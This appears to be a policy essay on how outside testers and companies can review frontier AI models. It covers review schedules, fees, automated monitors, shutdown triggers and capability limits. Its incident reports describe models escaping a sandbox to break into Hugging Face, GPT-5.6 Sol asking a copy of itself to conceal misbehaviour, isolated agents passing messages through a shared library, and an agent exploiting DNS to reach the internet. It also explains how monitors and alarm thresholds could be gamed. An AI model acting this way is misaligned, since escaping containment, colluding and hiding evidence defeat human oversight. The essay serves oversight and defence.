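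Reviewing companies at set intervals, instead of testing each model version, saves reviewer time only if developers release models often enough. Four developers that each release a version every eight weeks produce 26 versions a year. METR ran its second round of assessments from August to October 2026. Two rounds a year at four companies would make eight assessments, which would save time only if each took less than about three times as long as testing one version. Six METR employees worked at Anthropic in the autumn, so an assessment may well take longer than that. The advantage of set intervals is that reviews take no more time if developers release models twice as often.

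An assessment can also go out of date before the next one. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they more than triple in half a year. A short test of each major release would cover some of the gap between assessments.

The harder problem is that the company controls what the public may read, as Anthropic's redactions in October showed. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions took place and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can use the table to decide how far to trust a conclusion, though they still can't check it. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second opinion would be valuable. Another evaluator could give one under the same secrecy terms. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside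 frontier labs* announced a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, also grades companies. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of the company's work with outside testers. That same month, an OpenAI research model broke out of a test. The ranking may have been fair, since a company can assess risks better than its rivals and still miss one, but grading a company doesn't replace testing its individual models.

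### Testing before the release date

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026; roughly, "OpenAI publishes three-stage safeguards for AI in development"), reports that a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this. OpenAI did not plan to release that model, so a test tied to public release would not have covered it.

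The incident fits the argument for testing during training made by Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research. In the post that Axios quoted, he wrote that a smart misaligned model "will cause harm during training or internal evals already". Companies may also push a model harder in research than customers do later. OpenAI gave the example of setting 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

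OpenAI has since divided a model's life into three stages, which it described on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards.

| Stage | Where the model works | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In a sealed environment without internet access | Containment and monitoring |
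| Internal use | In employees' daily work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Alignment, filters that block dangerous requests, and monitoring |
| Public release | With customers | Alignment, the same kind of filters, and investigations afterwards |

A thorough review makes sense when a model moves from research to internal use, because the model then gains access to the company's own systems. OpenAI required an alignment test before its Astra model could go into wider internal use, according to its policy chief, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

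But OpenAI's own staff run these reviews, under an internal safety group and a board committee. Outside testers come in only at the last stage, and only for the most capable models. This arrangement has the same weakness as delegation in aviation, and OpenAI could reduce it by bringing in the outside testers one stage earlier. For a model that will be released to the public, this would take few extra hours, because the testers would run much the same tests sooner and repeat only those that later training might affect. It would add more work for research models that the company never releases, but the July incident is a good reason to accept the extra work.

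Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier tests, tighter containment and monitoring all help but don't solve the underlying problem. He thinks it is hard to securely contain something much smarter than the people building the containment. He may be right, and a badly contained test can do damage. But delaying the outside test would not make anyone safer, because the company would still be training and running the model.

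### Outside assessors and developer fees

Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the NSA both set the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decide which models meet it. Mingyan Liu objects, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), that this leaves no outside expert able to catch a mistake. She proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for the government under long-term agreements that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

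Liu accepts that another assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Her reasons address the need for facilities better than the need for staff time. The centres' AI specialists presumably have other projects, and checking the NSA's work would use some of the same 30 days. The proposal is a good way to catch errors, but it would relieve the shortage of reviewers only if the government also paid for extra people.

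California's legislature has passed two bills intended to build up a supply of private assessors. SB 813 would create a process for designating qualified, independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set registration and independence requirements for AI auditors. OpenAI endorsed both in September 2026, after they had passed, but would prefer federal rules, partly so that assessors meet the same security standards everywhere. Such standards could keep out poor auditors without adding good ones, and strict standards may shrink the supply at first.

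Developers could pay for the reviewers, as drug companies do. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 for each technical post, a body with 100 technical staff would cost $35 million a year, or $7 million from each of five developers. A tester that depends on its clients' fees has a reason to please them, but a government could weaken that incentive by collecting the fees itself and charging the same amount whatever the testers conclude.

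The FDA's history suggests how to design the fee. A flat annual fee would be better than a fee for each model, because charging per model would give developers a reason to bundle changes into fewer releases or describe a new model as an update. The law should also let the testers spend the money on models already in use, since for the first ten years of the FDA's drug fees, the money could not be spent on safety monitoring after approval. The fee should run for several years at a time. If Beth Barnes is right that skilled people are scarcer than money, a testing body will have to train some of its own staff, and few people will join a programme that might close within a year.

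### Automated tests and AI reviewers

Computers already run and score most AI tests. METR has released Hawk, its software for running evaluations on a very large scale, and at least one government unit can use it. Automated scoring works well when a program can check the answer, such as whether code runs correctly. A person still has to find out how the model got that answer, and this takes most of the human time.

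AI can do part of this reading as well. The system in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) works in steps:

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each word fragment.
2. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power.
3. The investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events.
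4. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages employees.

OpenAI said its monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company did not disclose how much of its total computing it monitors. Even so, no company could hire enough people to read everything its agents do, so the alternative to this kind of monitoring is to leave most of it unread.

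Using several AI reviewers helps less if they miss the same things. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 percent of dangerous runs. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 percent of dangerous runs will get past both. But if the second misses half of the runs that the first missed, 5 percent will. Models trained on similar data or made by the same company are likely to miss some of the same runs.

A reviewing model might also side with the model under review. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another left messages in a shared software library. No model was acting as a reviewer in either case, so this evidence is indirect, but it is enough reason not to let a model be the only reviewer of its own copies.

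A tester can reduce the risk by using a reviewing model from a different developer and having people read a random sample of the runs that the model passed. If one in 200 passed runs contains a serious violation, reading 600 gives about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. At half an hour each, that takes 300 hours. The readers should not see the model's verdict first, because they may repeat its mistakes.

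Machines can do nearly the whole review when someone has written down exactly what counts as correct. For example, if mathematicians write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step without anyone reading the proof. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 47,000 hours, or more than 23 working years, to read a proof of 17 million lines.

People would still have to check that the formal statement of the theorem means what mathematicians intend, but it is usually far shorter than the proof. Nobody can write an equally exact definition of a model that is safe to release. It would have to cover what people might ask of the model, which tools they might connect to it and how much harm is acceptable. A developer could perhaps prove a narrower claim, such as that a test environment has no route to the internet. The proof would apply to the real network only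 if the network matched its formal description, and one wrong setting could make them differ.

Companies in other dangerous industries support broader claims with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for good results. It called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour can emerge at each level of capability. AI can help write a safety case and look for gaps in it, but people will have to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

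### What should stop a model automatically?

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output. The system can stop that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if the system fails. The stop works even if the researcher's program has no off switch.

Staff can stop a job quickly only if they decide quickly to stop it. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training found a faulty setting in DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person started to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. Control Room would have helped if the delay was in shutting the job down, but not if staff were still deciding whether to do so.

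OpenAI had said in August that after a top-priority alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is a good default for a team short of time, because staff pause the activity when they are unsure. If the September alert was top-priority, staff should have paused the job about two hours earlier than they did.

The trigger for an automatic stop should be something a computer can recognise with little doubt. OpenAI's system now stops a job when it detects that a model in training has reached the internet. A model's use of a password from outside the task would also be a suitable trigger. Suspicious reasoning is a poor trigger, because a model may discuss cheating without intending to cheat.

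When violations are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make most alerts false. A company might run 100,000 research jobs a day, of which ten cross a forbidden boundary. A monitor that catches nine of the ten, but also flags one harmless job in 1,000, would produce about 109 alerts a day, and only 9 of them, or 8 percent, would be real. If the company stopped every flagged job, it would interrupt about 100 harmless ones, and at half an hour per alert, its staff would spend about 55 hours a day reviewing alerts. Stopping jobs automatically only for exact violations, and having people review the other alerts, would keep that work manageable.

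Staff who want to finish a training run may be tempted to raise the alarm threshold. An embedded evaluator could guard against this by receiving a log of every alert, override and change to the threshold. Models may also learn to avoid whatever sets off the alarm, much as traders change their behaviour when a price nears the point that triggers a halt. To guard against this, the company could avoid rewarding models in training for staying below the threshold, and could test the monitor with kinds of violation that the models have not met before.

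### Slowing the arrival of new models

Reviewers would have an easier job if capabilities grew more slowly. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a worldwide slowdown in an essay (Slashdot, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown*, 2026, quoting the New York Times). He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to Berkowitz's *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (2026). He had already raised concerns about slow institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compared them to Treebeard, the *Lord of the Rings* creature who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

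Dario Amodei's second essay on pacing the frontier proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and pacing the frontier in general.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later told MIT Technology Review that "we must establish a stopping point", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on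 a Stopping Point* (2026).

The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word fragment after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. A lower loss means better prediction. On OpenAI's private test code, loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 by the time the company's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

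Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's own curve, but he doubted that loss could serve as a limit. Loss leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning, after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. A limit on loss would therefore encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned might be more dangerous. He also thought the measure was easy to game, and each company tests on its own code, so their figures aren't comparable.

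Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes a similar weakness in rules that depend on computing power. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining used 90 to 99 percent of a model's training computation. Developers now rely much more on later stages, which the rules often don't count.

Pachocki's proposal partly answers Kaplan, since it would combine loss with other measurements. An outside tester could also make the figures comparable by scoring every company's models on the same unpublished text. The tester would have to measure loss per character, because companies divide text into fragments differently. This measurement would not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, so the limits would still require tests of what finished models can do, which need reviewers.

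Critics doubt that such limits would bind anyone. The education researcher Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed OpenAI's plan as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". He has a point. As Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI has shown that one company can slow down briefly, though keeping a limit for years while rivals carry on would be much harder. It stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in the summer, and it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

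Slowing down could also do harm. Altman and Brockman themselves argue that AI is helping to find treatments for diseases and defend against cyberattacks, and a delay would postpone some of those benefits. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a brief period in which AI gives defenders an advantage over attackers. If only the most careful companies slowed down, others could catch up, and that period might end with fewer systems repaired. This is a strong argument against one company stopping alone, but a weaker one against an agreement that covers all the leading developers and lets security teams keep using the best existing models.

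A company below a capability limit could still release a new version every few weeks, so the limit would help reviewers mainly by making tests last longer. If time horizons took twice as long to double, each test suite would last about twice as long, and testers could spend less of their time writing new tasks.

### Splitting 10,000 reviewer hours

Until submissions slow down, a testing body has to divide its limited hours among them. Suppose it has 10,000 hours a year for evaluations, about what five full-time testers can work, and developers send it eight major releases and 40 minor updates. The table compares three ways to divide the hours.

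| Plan | Each of 8 major releases | Each of 40 minor updates | Random in-depth checks of minor updates | Company assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 208 hours | 208 hours | None | None |
| Larger share for major releases | 800 hours | 40 hours | 5, at 400 hours each | None |
| Companies first | 150 hours | 10 hours | 1, at 400 hours | 4, at 2,000 hours each |

Giving each model an equal share of reviewers' time wastes hours on small changes and leaves too little for important ones. If a major model often cheats, reading the flagged runs alone could take 300 hours, which is more than its share.

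The second plan gives each major release 800 hours, or four weeks' work for all five testers. In the other weeks, the testers screen each minor update with automated tests, and one person spends a week studying anything that changed. The plan includes five random checks because a developer may call a major change minor, or fail to notice that a small change had large effects. Each update has a one-in-eight chance of a full check, but a developer with ten updates a year has a 78 percent chance of getting at least one.

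Random checks find only some of the faults. If four of the 40 updates have a serious fault that the screening missed, five checks have a 43 percent chance of including at least one of them. Ten checks would raise that to 70 percent but cut the time for each major release from 800 hours to 550. Five seems a reasonable start, and the testers could move more hours to random checks if they keep finding problems that way.

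The third plan suits testers who have deep access to the companies. Two thousand hours would let six people work inside a developer for about two months. They could examine models that never reach the public, such as the one that broke into Hugging Face, but they would have little time left to review individual releases. A government body without a right of access would do better with the second plan.

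Major releases may also arrive together. Five testers have 840 hours in a 30-day window, so two simultaneous releases would get about 420 hours each, even though the annual budget allows 800 for each. The testing body could ask developers to share their release schedules in advance and postpone screening minor updates during busy months. It should also publish the number of random checks and the rules for calling a release major, but keep secret which updates it will check at random.
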